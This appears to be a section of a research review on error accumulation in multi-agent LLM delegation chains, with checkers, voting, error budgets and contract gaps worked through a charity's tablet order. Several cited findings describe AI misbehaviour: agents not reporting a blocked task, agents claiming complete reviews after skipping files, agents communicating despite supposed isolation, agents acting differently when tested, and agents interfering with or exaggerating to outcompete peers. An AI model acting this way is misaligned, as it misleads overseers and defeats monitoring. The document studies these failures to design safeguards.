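*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates both kinds of loss from existing records of agents at work. It models a system as a tree of agents. The agents at the bottom discover N findings, such as facts or test results, and each agent above them summarizes the items it receives, until a summary reaches the root, the agent at the top. The yield is the expected number of findings that reach the root.

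Suppose an agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ).

C is the chance that an item survives when it arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for attention. If the tree has k tiers and every agent receives the same number of items, then b^k = N. Each finding has to survive k summaries, so the yield is

N × (C × b^(−δ))^k = C^k × N^(1−δ).

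The second factor is the same for any number of tiers, so giving each agent fewer items to read does not raise the overall yield. Each extra tier also multiplies the yield by C, which cannot exceed 1. When r(b) = 1/b, every tree delivers exactly one finding on average, whatever its size or shape.

He estimated δ at 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.38) from 600 records of research agents that searched the web and then chose sources to read. In a related fit, an agent that finds four times as many sources uses only about 2.3 times as many.

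To estimate C, He took the 550 searches that returned a single result and counted how often the agent mentioned that result in its next turn. This gave a C of 0.571, with an interval from 0.527 to 0.615. The figure measures what one agent carries forward from its own search, not what survives in a report to another agent. It also counts a result as lost if the agent had no use for it. Zeng's strong agents kept nearly everything because their instructions required it, so 0.571 is a poor estimate for a hand-off that must preserve a fixed list of constraints. In addition, He assumes that C is the same at every tier, although a sub-agent's report is quite different from a search result.

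### MAST and the loss from misunderstood briefs

He's third constant, μ, is the probability that an agent-to-agent brief leads to work that matches what the delegating agent asked for. It comes from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 with an annotated dataset. He describes the dataset as 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, with labels for fourteen kinds of failure in three categories: faulty specifications and system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify work or stop at the right time. Misalignment between agents appears in 53.3% of runs, and 75.3% have at least one failure.

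MAST labels whole runs, so He had to work out a rate per brief. Like *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, He modeled the chance that a run contains a misalignment as 1 − (1 − q)^h, where q is the probability that a brief goes wrong and h is the number of hand-offs.

The model also gives each framework its own base rate of misalignment, which doesn't depend on the number of hand-offs. After excluding two frameworks and a few unusable runs, He fitted the model to 1,012 runs and found that μ = 1 − q = 0.939, with an interval from 0.935 to 0.960, which means that about one brief in sixteen goes wrong.

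This estimate depends on variation in the number of hand-offs between runs of the same framework, and only two frameworks vary enough to be informative. In Magentic, misalignment clearly rises with the number of hand-offs. It also seems to rise in ChatDev, but that result could easily be chance. He concludes that essentially one framework supports the model. MetaGPT almost always makes four hand-offs and has misalignment in 63.2% of its runs. At 0.939 per brief, four hand-offs would explain misalignment in only about 22% of runs, so the rest is attributed to MetaGPT's base rate in He's model.

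He names two biases that make μ look lower than it is. Runs that go wrong tend to loop and produce extra hand-offs, and the model treats every misaligned brief as a total loss, although the work is often still partly useful. The true penalty for depth is therefore probably smaller than the estimate. The runs also come from benchmarks, not everyday use.

Each extra tier multiplies the share of findings kept by C × μ, or 0.536. Two tiers therefore keep 53.6% of the findings that a single agent keeps, three keep 28.7% and four keep 15.4%.

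He's argument for using more than one tier is that the extra tiers protect the root from errors. The root's context lasts for the whole task, so a wrong item stays in it, while an error in a sub-agent's context can disappear when the sub-agent finishes. With N findings and k tiers, the root reads only N^(1/k) items. If each item has probability ε of being wrong, the root avoids all errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). The table applies this to 100 findings with ε at 2%.

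| Tiers | Findings kept, relative to one tier | Chance of an error-free root | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

At the error rate He measured in production tool calls, about 4.6%, two tiers give the best product for a typical coding session and three for one of the largest. The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the size of the task.

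This result depends heavily on assuming that a single wrong item ruins the task, which He admits is too harsh. Without that assumption, one tier always has the highest yield. The same model implies that 70.1% of 7,244 recorded Claude Code and Codex sessions should have used two or more tiers, but only 7.8% did, and none went deeper than one level of sub-agents. He gets closer to the observed share by replacing the error term with the cost of tokens. With that change, two tiers find more than a single agent for the same money only above about 403 findings. The case for two or three tiers is therefore much weaker than the case that each extra summary loses something.

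### Whether errors are independent

He's formula for misalignment and the geometric curve both assume that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at the next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of research on long agent tasks, treats this assumption as a null model, a baseline for comparison, rather than a law. It cites coding agents that show warning signs before they fail, and failures that cluster at one stage of a task. It also cites Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered, and these breakdowns had no clear connection to how full its context was.

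Some steps can also do more damage than others. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most unrecoverable pipeline failures began with a bad plan in the first step, although it used models that are now old. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the chance that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between stages to 89.3% at the last, so an error is less likely to be repaired the further it has traveled.

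The independent model still fits some results reasonably well, including the small model's precise prose in Zeng's relay and the misalignment rates in Magentic. An assessor can check whether it fits a particular chain by comparing an agent's failure rates after correct and faulty hand-offs. Suppose the search agent fails in 5% of runs with a correct brief and 40% with a damaged one. A single failure rate for the search agent would hide most of the effect of damaged briefs, and improving the procurement agent's briefs might help more than replacing the search agent.

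### From lost content to lost welfare

Most of these experiments count surviving facts, correct answers or broken rules. They rarely measure whether the last agent ranks the options as the principal would, or how much the principal lost. Zeng and He weight every item equally, the twelve facts in Zeng's experiment and the findings in He's. DELEGATE-52 weights parts of a document differently, such as 40% for a recipe's ingredients and 20% for its tips, but the researchers chose those weights, not a user.

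Before the first run of the depth test, the charity can score all eleven sellers in the simulated market by its own values. The assessor can then plot the charity's average score and the share of constraints that survived against the number of links. The assessor can also ask the last agent to rank the sellers and count how many of the 55 pairs it puts in a different order from the charity.

These measurements could change the choice of chain. Suppose one chain drops the request for spare charging cables in 20% of orders, and the charity loses 1 point each time. In 5% of orders, another chain drops the requirement that the tablets run the school's software, and the charity loses 100 points each time. The second chain preserves more of the request, but the charity loses an average of 5 points per order with it, compared with 0.2 with the first.

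## Keeping errors from accumulating

Once the charity has measured its chain, it can decide which remedies are worth adopting. Each remedy changes a different number in the calculation, such as a link's error rate, the factor by which later agents magnify a mistake, or the number of links. The examples here use the five-link version of the tablet order, in which the payment agent appoints another agent to arrange delivery.

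### Giving every agent the original request

If each agent sees only the brief from the agent above it, the charity's request reaches the delivery agent after four retellings. If each retelling has a 3% chance of dropping the deadline, the deadline fails to reach the delivery agent in 11.5% of orders. If the original request accompanies every brief, the delivery agent only has to read that request correctly. If the agent overlooks the deadline 3% of the time, the deadline is lost in 3% of orders, however long the chain is.

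An agent can also use the original request to correct errors in its brief, which lowers the amplification factor. The agents in Zeng's relays had no original request to check a wrong name against. Bu and colleagues' worst-affected pipeline recovered more than half of its loss when later stages also saw the original problem.

This remedy takes little effort but needs some care. Software should attach the original request, since agents that copy it themselves may leave parts out, and should remove anything an agent has no permission to see, such as bank details. The request may also conflict with an agent's brief. An agent may use the request to question its brief, but not to give itself more authority. If the charity allows $40,000 and the procurement agent sets a limit of $38,000, the search agent should keep to $38,000.

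If the charity's request never mentions that the tablets must run the school's software, none of the five agents can learn this from it. Agents that run on the same model may also misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, in which case comparing the brief with the request wouldn't reveal the error.

The request also doesn't help with reports sent back up the chain. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that had to look up economic growth figures on the World Bank's website, where a policy against automated access blocked it. The agent did not report this, and the delegating agent kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

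### Checking and retrying at each hand-off

A checker can examine each agent's work before the next agent uses it, and make the agent start again if it finds a mistake. Let q be the probability that an attempt is wrong, and c the probability that the checker detects a wrong attempt. Assume for now that the checker never rejects correct work. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- It is correct and passes, with probability 1 − q.
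- It is wrong and passes, with probability q(1 − c).
- It is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability qc, so the agent tries again.

Only the first two end the process. The probability that the accepted work is wrong is therefore

q(1 − c) / [(1 − q) + q(1 − c)] = q(1 − c) / (1 − qc).

With q at 5% and c at 90%, this is about 0.52%. A five-link chain then fails 2.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% without checks. Each link needs 1/(1 − qc), or about 1.05, attempts on average, so most of the extra work comes from the checks. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct work, the average rises to about 1.16 attempts.

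Early checks are more useful than late ones, because later agents can make a mistake harder to detect. In the financial pipeline in *The Hallucination Snowball*, only 16.2% of inserted errors survived when software checked the figures after every hand-off, while a single check at the end barely helped. The first check alone caught nearly as many errors as all three together. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of early checks, because the final check could not send work back. The software also had the correct figures to compare with, which a real checker often lacks.

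The checks did not always repair the errors they caught. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the correction, which left a gap in the report. The charity's software should therefore put a corrected price into the next brief rather than rely on an agent to copy it from a comment.

A check on incoming work also can't catch a mistake that the receiving agent makes later. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that, in its model, errors persist for this reason even when the checks are perfect. The payment agent's work therefore needs a check after the agent prepares the payment and before the bank receives it.

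### How often checkers approve wrong work

A detection rate of 90% is optimistic for many current agents. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. For each run, they recreated the computer's state when the agent first had a complete solution, then ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it.

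The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, but detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected, so they corrected about 30% of errors overall. If the same rates applied to the tablet order, with q at 5%, the five-link chain would still fail about 16% of the time.

When an agent found no error, its solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. That figure depends on how many solutions were wrong, and these tasks were hard. If only 5% of solutions were wrong, the same detection rates would mean that about 98% of those that passed were correct. The agents were also checking their own work, so the results may not apply to a separate checker.

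*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged an explicit error message from a tool in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. It also cites coding agents that skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A checker should therefore list what it examined and where, so that anyone relying on its approval can see what it skipped.

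Even a diligent reviewer may lack the evidence needed to catch an error. In one example from *The Hallucination Snowball*, the first stage changes a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The final reviewer has no source documents, so it can only check whether the report is consistent, and it approves the false figure.

### When retries repeat the same mistake

The formula for checking and retrying assumes that retries are independent, so a new attempt is as likely to be correct as the first. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives figures that contradict this. Verdent reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three.

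Yang attributes this to failed attempts that stay in the agent's context and mislead it. Yang's model gives each later attempt a lower success rate than the first, and setting that lower rate to 11.3% reproduces Verdent's result. The match is weak support for the explanation, because a model with one adjustable number can always match one figure.

Two other systems started afresh for each attempt, but their attempts were still far from independent. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% in five, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes this to some problems being harder than others, which could also explain much of Verdent's gap. Clearing the context before a retry takes little effort and probably helps, but it doesn't reduce the difficulty of the problem itself.

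Hard cases are dangerous if the system allows unlimited retries. Suppose the search agent gets the same 1% of orders wrong on every attempt, and the rest of its 5% error rate is spread evenly over the other orders. For the hard orders, the checker rejects wrong answers until it misses one, so a wrong answer always gets through. The link's final error rate rises from 0.52% to about 1.4%. If every link behaves this way, the chain fails about 7% of the time.

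The charity can prevent this by allowing two attempts and then requiring a report. The checker would still wrongly pass 19% of the hard orders, and the other 81% would reach the charity as unsolved.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a condition for choosing the number of attempts. If N steps share a total failure allowance δ, and each step may use up to R attempts, the allowance is sufficient when

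ρ^R + α ≤ δ/N.

Each extra attempt shrinks the first term, but retries cannot lower α. In the charity's chain, α comes from wrong work that passes a check. It is 0.52% per link, so retries cannot reduce the failure rate of five links below about 2.6%.

### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

Suppose the checker always misses a fifth of the agent's errors because both run on the same model and make the same misjudgments. If it detects 90% of the rest, its overall detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The final error rate at each link is then about 1.5%, and the five-link chain fails about 7% of the time instead of 2.6%.

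More checks of the same kind would help only a little. Even if they caught every error outside the blind spot, about 1% of the accepted work at each link would be wrong, and the chain would still fail 5.1% of the time.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends this to errors that vary in how likely they are to fool a checker. Errors that pass one check tend to be those that would also pass the next, so each further check helps less. In Han's main example, half the work is wrong at the start and a check accepts 30% of errors on average. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the accepted work would be wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. Extra checks can do harm if they reject too much correct work, because the errors that fool every checker then make up a growing share of what passes.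 Han's results come from mathematics and simulated data, so the charity has to measure the size of the effect in a real chain.

The assessor can test whether repeated checks are independent by having the checker examine each of the agent's past errors twice. If each check accepts 30% of errors and the checks are independent, both will accept the same error 9% of the time. In Han's example, both accept it about 15% of the time. The test must use the agent's own errors, since a checker may easily catch invented mistakes and still miss the ones this agent tends to make. To find out whether the checker misses errors because it shares a model with the agent, the assessor can compare how often it accepts errors from its own model and from other models, without telling it which model made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses this design for questions about medical images.

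Switching to a different model may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the defects found by two reviewers overlapped by 52.2% when both used the same model and by 37–46% when they used different ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16–21%. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge tended to be wrong in the same places, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

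These studies use different tasks and different measures of overlap, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. I expect that giving the checker different evidence would help more. If the search agent relies on an old stock page, a second model reading the same page will probably approve its choice, whereas a call to the supplier's ordering system would show that the tablets have sold out.

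### Voting and the million-step experiment

Instead of checking one answer, the charity can ask several agents the same question and take the answer that wins the vote. One rule is to keep asking until an answer leads by k votes. If each vote is correct with probability p, above one half, and the wrong votes all go to a single alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

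With p at 95% and a lead of two votes, the error rate at each link falls from 5% to 0.28%, and the five-link chain fails 1.4% of the time. Each link needs about 2.2 votes on average. These figures again assume independent errors.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this rule. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

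MAKER gave each move to a separate agent, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

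The required lead grows only slowly as the task gets longer. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

Very small steps make voting affordable. Two agents can easily agree on one move, but if each had to produce 1,000 moves, a single error would spoil the whole answer and their answers would rarely match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with the same 1% error rate, 1,000-move tasks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single moves. The puzzle also suits voting because each move has one correct answer and the next agent needs to know only the position of the disks.

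Even in this puzzle, errors were not fully independent. The first two votes for a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, though discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem. One move took 18 rounds of voting because agents kept proposing the same illegal move.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried single-step agents and the same voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n pieces swap places. With o4-mini, voting succeeded in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 96% of runs at n = 16 but none at n = 15, so length alone can't explain the failures. They came from a few hard steps where the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so more votes only confirmed the wrong move.

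Pushkin and Abbé's test did not include MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, so it is not a full replication. Their own method has agents look up to eight moves ahead when the first votes disagree, which exposes some of the mistakes. It raised o4-mini's success rate at 13 from 0% to 76%. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that a vote among several models might get some of them right.

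However, using several models doesn't always help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

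Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that a large majority may reflect a single mistake if all the voters received the same faulty evidence. The charity could usefully have three agents read the total price from a quote, since their answers either match or don't. Voting on a procurement brief would be harder because two good briefs may share few words. A vote on which seller is best would mean little if all three agents had read the same outdated page.

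### Shorter chains and stops for approval

With a 5% error rate at each link, a chain of three links fails 14.3% of the time and a chain of five fails 22.6%. But an agent that takes over another's job may do both jobs worse. If merging the five roles into three raises the error rate above 8.2% per link, the shorter chain is less reliable than the original. The charity should therefore test the merged agents before removing links, even though He found that each extra tier loses information.

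The charity can also keep all five agents and have someone on its staff approve the seller before the payment agent acts. The first three links produce a wrong choice 14.3% of the time. If the reviewer catches 90% of these and has the agents start again, the error rate after review falls to 1.6%. With the errors added by the last two links, the whole chain fails 11.2% of the time, about half the original rate. But the reviewer has to check every order and send back about one in eight.

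Human approval is most valuable just before an action the agents can't undo. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter stopping points for actions such as financial trades, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organization. They also ask how many agents a person can oversee before fatigue sets in. If the charity has to approve forty routine messages a day, it may catch far fewer than 90% of the errors in the one order that matters.

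### Dividing an error budget

An error budget divides the total failure probability that the charity allows among the links in the chain. The chain's failure rate can't exceed the sum of the links' failure rates, even if their failures are related, so the shares only need to add up to the total.

Suppose the charity allows 5%. It reserves 1% for the four hand-offs between agents, where a file may arrive incomplete or a message may go missing even if both agents do their jobs. This leaves 4% for the five agents, or 0.8% each if they share it equally.

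Dividing the failure allowance equally wastes money if one agent is harder to improve than the others. Suppose it costs $1/ε per order to reduce an agent's failure rate to ε percent, but $16/ε for the search agent. If agent i's cost is aᵢ/εᵢ, the total cost is lowest when each agent's share is proportional to √aᵢ, so the search agent should have four times as large a share as each of the others.

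| | Equal shares | Shares by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Procurement agent | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Search agent | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Payment agent | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Delivery agent | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Hand-offs | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Cost per order | $25 | $16 |

The charity may want to adjust the result by hand. A payment to the wrong account is worse than a late delivery, so the charity might give the payment agent a smaller share of the allowed error, even though this raises the cost.

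The same reasoning applies to computing power. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) works through an example in which five agents share 12,000 tokens. The best division gives more to the agents that improve slowly with extra tokens, and makes the workflow more reliable than equal or proportional shares do. *Sherlock* (2025) applies a similar idea to checking. It identifies the most error-prone steps in a workflow, puts expensive checks only there, and returns to the last verified output if a check fails. Checking cost 26% less than with a method that searches for a good arrangement of checks by random sampling.

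Suppose tests show that the search agent actually fails in 4% of orders. That failure rate and the reserve for hand-offs use up the 5%, so the other four agents would have to be perfect. If they keep to their 0.5% shares, the chain may fail in up to 7% of orders. Halving the failure rates of all four would cost another $8 per order and reduce that limit only to 6%.

The money is better spent on the search agent. To cut its failure rate from 4% to 2%, a checker has to detect only about 51% of its errors, if each retry is independent of the last. The agents studied by Luo and colleagues detected more than that but repaired only about half of the errors they found. At those rates, the search agent would still fail in 2.8% of orders, and the limit for the chain would be 5.8%. The charity would then have to accept the 5.8% limit, find a checker with better evidence, or approve the seller itself.

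## Failures that remain when every agent meets its contract

An error budget covers only the failures that the contracts define. Suppose every agent in the charity's five-link chain meets its contract and the contracts compose correctly. The charity can still get a bad result if its own contract leaves something out, or if an assumption about the agents is false.

### What the principal never wrote down

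The charity's contract requires 200 tablets to arrive at the school by September 1. The delivery agent has a courier leave them at the school gate on August 25, when the building is closed for the summer, and someone steals them. Every brief in the chain is a valid refinement of the charity's request, but the charity never specified that someone had to be there to receive the tablets.

Economists and lawyers regard such gaps as normal. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), people can't foresee every situation a contract might have to cover, writing terms for the situations they do foresee takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the conditions that matter. It argues that reward functions for AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. These gaps can cause losses even without a conflict of interest. In an example from *Data Governance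 for Generative and Agentic AI*, an agent required to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved.

Adding more terms to a contract can even make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research finding that paying teachers for test scores can draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Likewise, a strict price target could lead the search agent to neglect sturdiness if nobody measures it.

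People cope with incomplete contracts by relying on implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom would make the worker answerable for breaking it. They therefore recommend building AI systems that can consult such outside norms to fill gaps.

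This is difficult because the right answer depends on the situation. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, but not if the vase were sacred to the patients. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that a human agent may see that information is too sensitive to delegate a task, while an AI agent may need clear instructions. A current language model would probably know not to leave tablets outside a school if it knew the school was empty. In a chain, the agent that books the courier may not know this, even if another agent does.

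When such a gap causes a loss, the charity needs to know where it arose. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) separates failures of disclosure, translation and execution. For the stolen tablets, the charity would check whether it mentioned the holiday, whether a brief left the holiday out, and whether the delivery agent ignored it. Contracts between agents can help with failures of translation and execution, but not of disclosure.

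### Permitted acts that cause harm together

Suppose one of the tablets is for a blind pupil. The search agent tells the supplier that one tablet needs a screen reader, the payment agent gives the school's name for the invoice, and the delivery agent asks for that tablet to go to the class of seven-year-olds. Each agent's contract allows it to share its detail, and no single detail identifies the child. But of the school's 300 pupils, 40 are seven and only one of those is blind, so the supplier can combine the details to work out who the child is.

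*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes this kind of disclosure as the one that step-by-step controls address least. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, explain why a local check can't reliably catch it. The delivery agent's disclosure is harmful only if the search agent has mentioned the screen reader, but the delivery agent sees the same information either way, so it can't tell whether its disclosure is harmful.

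The charity can instead write a global invariant, a rule that the whole system must obey. For example, no supplier may learn all three of a pupil's school, age and disability. The assessor can then compare the composed contract with this rule and see the gap, because the agents' separate guarantees don't imply the rule. To enforce it, the agents need a shared record of what each supplier already knows.

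Wu and Gong's system attaches a signed label to data that records where the data came from and what restrictions apply. The label stays attached when an agent rewrites the text. In tests on 160 workflows that Wu and Gong designed to break company policies, eight models committed violations in 14–98% of cases without the system and in 3–6% with it. Wu and Gong attribute the remaining violations to mistakes in identifying sensitive data, mostly where the harm came from combining several facts or from patterns over time.

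The proof that the system catches every violation assumes that each violation can be detected from a single department's records. That assumption fails in the blind pupil's case if each agent records only its own disclosure.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a shared history directly. An attacker with a correct plan for combining answers questioned several agents that each held part of a secret. In the best defense, the agents shared their past answers and voted on each question, refusing it if any agent voted to refuse. This blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions, compared with 31–39% for two of the models when each agent reasoned by itself. Harmless tasks still succeeded 66–70% of the time, about the same as before.

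However, someone has to decide which combinations are dangerous, and 20 possible details produce 1,140 combinations of three. A shared record also can't include what the supplier has learned elsewhere, such as from a school newsletter.

Permitted acts can also harm another agent's work without revealing anything. In one simulation in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two agents each had to resolve a security incident and competed for a single escalation slot. A monitor stopped them from altering each other's incidents, which prevented most of the avoidable missed deadlines. But it still let an agent exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take the slot, because doing so was within the agent's authority.

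### Communication that the contracts assume away

Calculations for a chain often assume that agents communicate only through known hand-offs. Suppose three agents check every quote, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If they work independently, 0.1% of the wrong quotes get past all three. But if the second and third agents copy the first one's verdict from a shared folder, 10% do. Each agent still meets a contract that requires it to miss no more than 10%.

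Isolation can fail in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes OpenAI agents that exchanged messages even though they were supposedly isolated.

The assessor should treat isolation like any other assumption and ask which component guarantees it. Software can block access to shared files and networks. The assessor can also put a distinctive made-up fact in one agent's brief and check whether it appears in another agent's work. This test can reveal a leak but can't prove the agents are isolated, because they might use a different route later. Agents also need some channels to do their jobs, and DelegateGuard's tests showed that a permitted comment can carry a secret.

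Calculations that don't assume independence, such as adding up the links' failure rates, are safer. The charity should assume that the three checkers together catch 90% of errors until it has good evidence that they work independently.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

Suppose the search agent fails in 1% of test orders, which use invented suppliers and no real money. If it can tell these from real orders, it might fail in 20% of the real ones. If the other four links each fail 1% of the time, the chain would then fail in 23.2% of real orders, rather than the 4.9% expected from the tests.

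Test results can mislead even when an agent doesn't recognize the test. In another of Kanchi's experiments, agents had permission to interfere with a competitor's work, but their assignments did not cover it. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether their list of suggested actions included the interference, and whether the list stated its payoff. None of the three models interfered when the list left it out, although they still had the tool. When all three conditions encouraged interference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18.

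An assessor who tested only the version without the listed action would have seen no violations in 52 runs. The usual statistical calculation would put the violation rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, but that limit accounts only for sampling error, not for a change in how someone presents the task.

A worst-case guarantee can still hold after such a change because it covers everything the agent can do, however often the agent does it. A payment system that refuses transfers above $40,000 enforces that limit whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. An 80-point threshold for permitted sellers still limits the charity's loss if an agent deliberately chooses the worst permitted seller. An average guarantee depends on how often the agent makes each choice, so it fails when those frequencies change.

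The worst-case limit must come from a proof or from software that enforces it. If the assessor instead uses the largest loss observed in tests, an agent that behaves better in tests than in deployment can make the limit too low as well.

The charity can estimate an average more reliably by auditing real orders chosen at random after the agents have finished, so the agents can't know which orders to handle carefully. But if an agent misbehaves in only one order in 1,000, a random audit of 100 orders has less than a 10% chance of including one of those orders. The harm has also already happened by the time of the audit.

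### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

People often delegate to others whose goals differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this makes sense, considering the agent's alignment (how closely its values match the principal's), accuracy (how well its beliefs match the facts) and reach (which options and problems it has access to).

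Suppose the charity's staff know only a few sellers, the best of which is worth 80 points. The assistant can search the whole market, where the best one is worth 96. It loses 5 points by misjudging delivery dates and 3 by favoring sellers that reply quickly, so the charity gets 88. Delegation is worthwhile despite the misalignment, because the assistant's wider reach adds 16 points and its faults lose only 8. Reach can also make things worse if it gives an agent access to more harmful options.

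This is delegation in one context. Universal delegation, where the principal would trust the agent with any decision, is much more demanding. If the two share the same values, it requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. In other words, if the charity learns that the agent expects a result of at least 80, the charity must also expect at least 80.

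If the charity and the agent may have different values, the charity must consider what it would prefer after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. Whenever the charity would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer that act too. Otherwise, the agent could face a choice between just those two acts, and the charity would do better by choosing for itself. This proof assumes a wide range of possible acts. If the agent will only ever buy tablets, disagreements about other matters may never cause a loss.

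Herrmann and colleagues also propose a score for deciding whether to delegate before the exact problem is known. Because the score adds a penalty for missed gains, a principal who follows it can lose money on average by delegating. In one example, a principal can leave a box closed and earn nothing, or pay an expert $50 to decide whether to open it. Hiring the expert scores better, even though the expert's decisions earn only about $23 on average before the fee. Comparing expected welfare directly avoids this problem.

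### Whether the result extends to a chain

Herrmann and colleagues consider only one delegation at a time. For a single context, their result doesn't extend link by link, because each agent decides whether to delegate according to its own values. The assistant might, for example, care more about speed than the charity does.

| Who chooses the seller | Value to the charity | Value to the assistant |
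|---|---|---|
| Charity's staff | 80 | 70 |
| Assistant | 88 | 85 |
| Procurement agent | 76 | 92 |

The charity gains 8 points by delegating to the assistant, and the assistant gains 7 points on its own scale by delegating to the procurement agent. But the charity ends up with 76 points, fewer than its staff would have achieved. It should use the assistant and forbid further delegation.

The charity can still apply the single-delegation test to the whole chain by treating the chain as one agent and comparing 76 with 80. Or it can measure each delegation on the charity's own scale. If no delegation lowers the charity's expected welfare, the chain does at least as well as the staff, because the sum telescopes.

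Universal delegation does compose if the trust also covers the decision to delegate. Suppose the charity would trust the assistant with any decision, including whether to delegate, and the assistant, whatever it turns out to believe and value, would trust the procurement agent with any decision. The charity should then accept the assistant's judgment that the procurement agent will do at least as well. But real agents are unlikely to deserve such complete trust. Evidence that the assistant buys tablets well doesn't show that it chooses other agents well, so the charity should test that skill separately.

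### Measuring loss against the mandate

Another way to score a chain is to compare what it did with the best it was authorized to do. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do for a principal, which the principal can revoke. The mandate-relative agency loss is

L = V(b₁) − V(b₂),

where b₁ is the best behavior within the agent's authority, b₂ is what the agent did, and V is their value according to the mandate. The evaluator judges both using the best information available, even if the agent didn't have it. If the best permitted seller is worth 96 and the agent chooses one worth 85 because of an old stock page, the loss is 11.

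This loss can't be negative because Ferreira scores violations of authority separately. If an agent pays $43,000 for tablets worth 99 points, the charity records a violation, not a gain of 3 points. The evaluator of a chain should use the charity's original mandate, not the last agent's brief.

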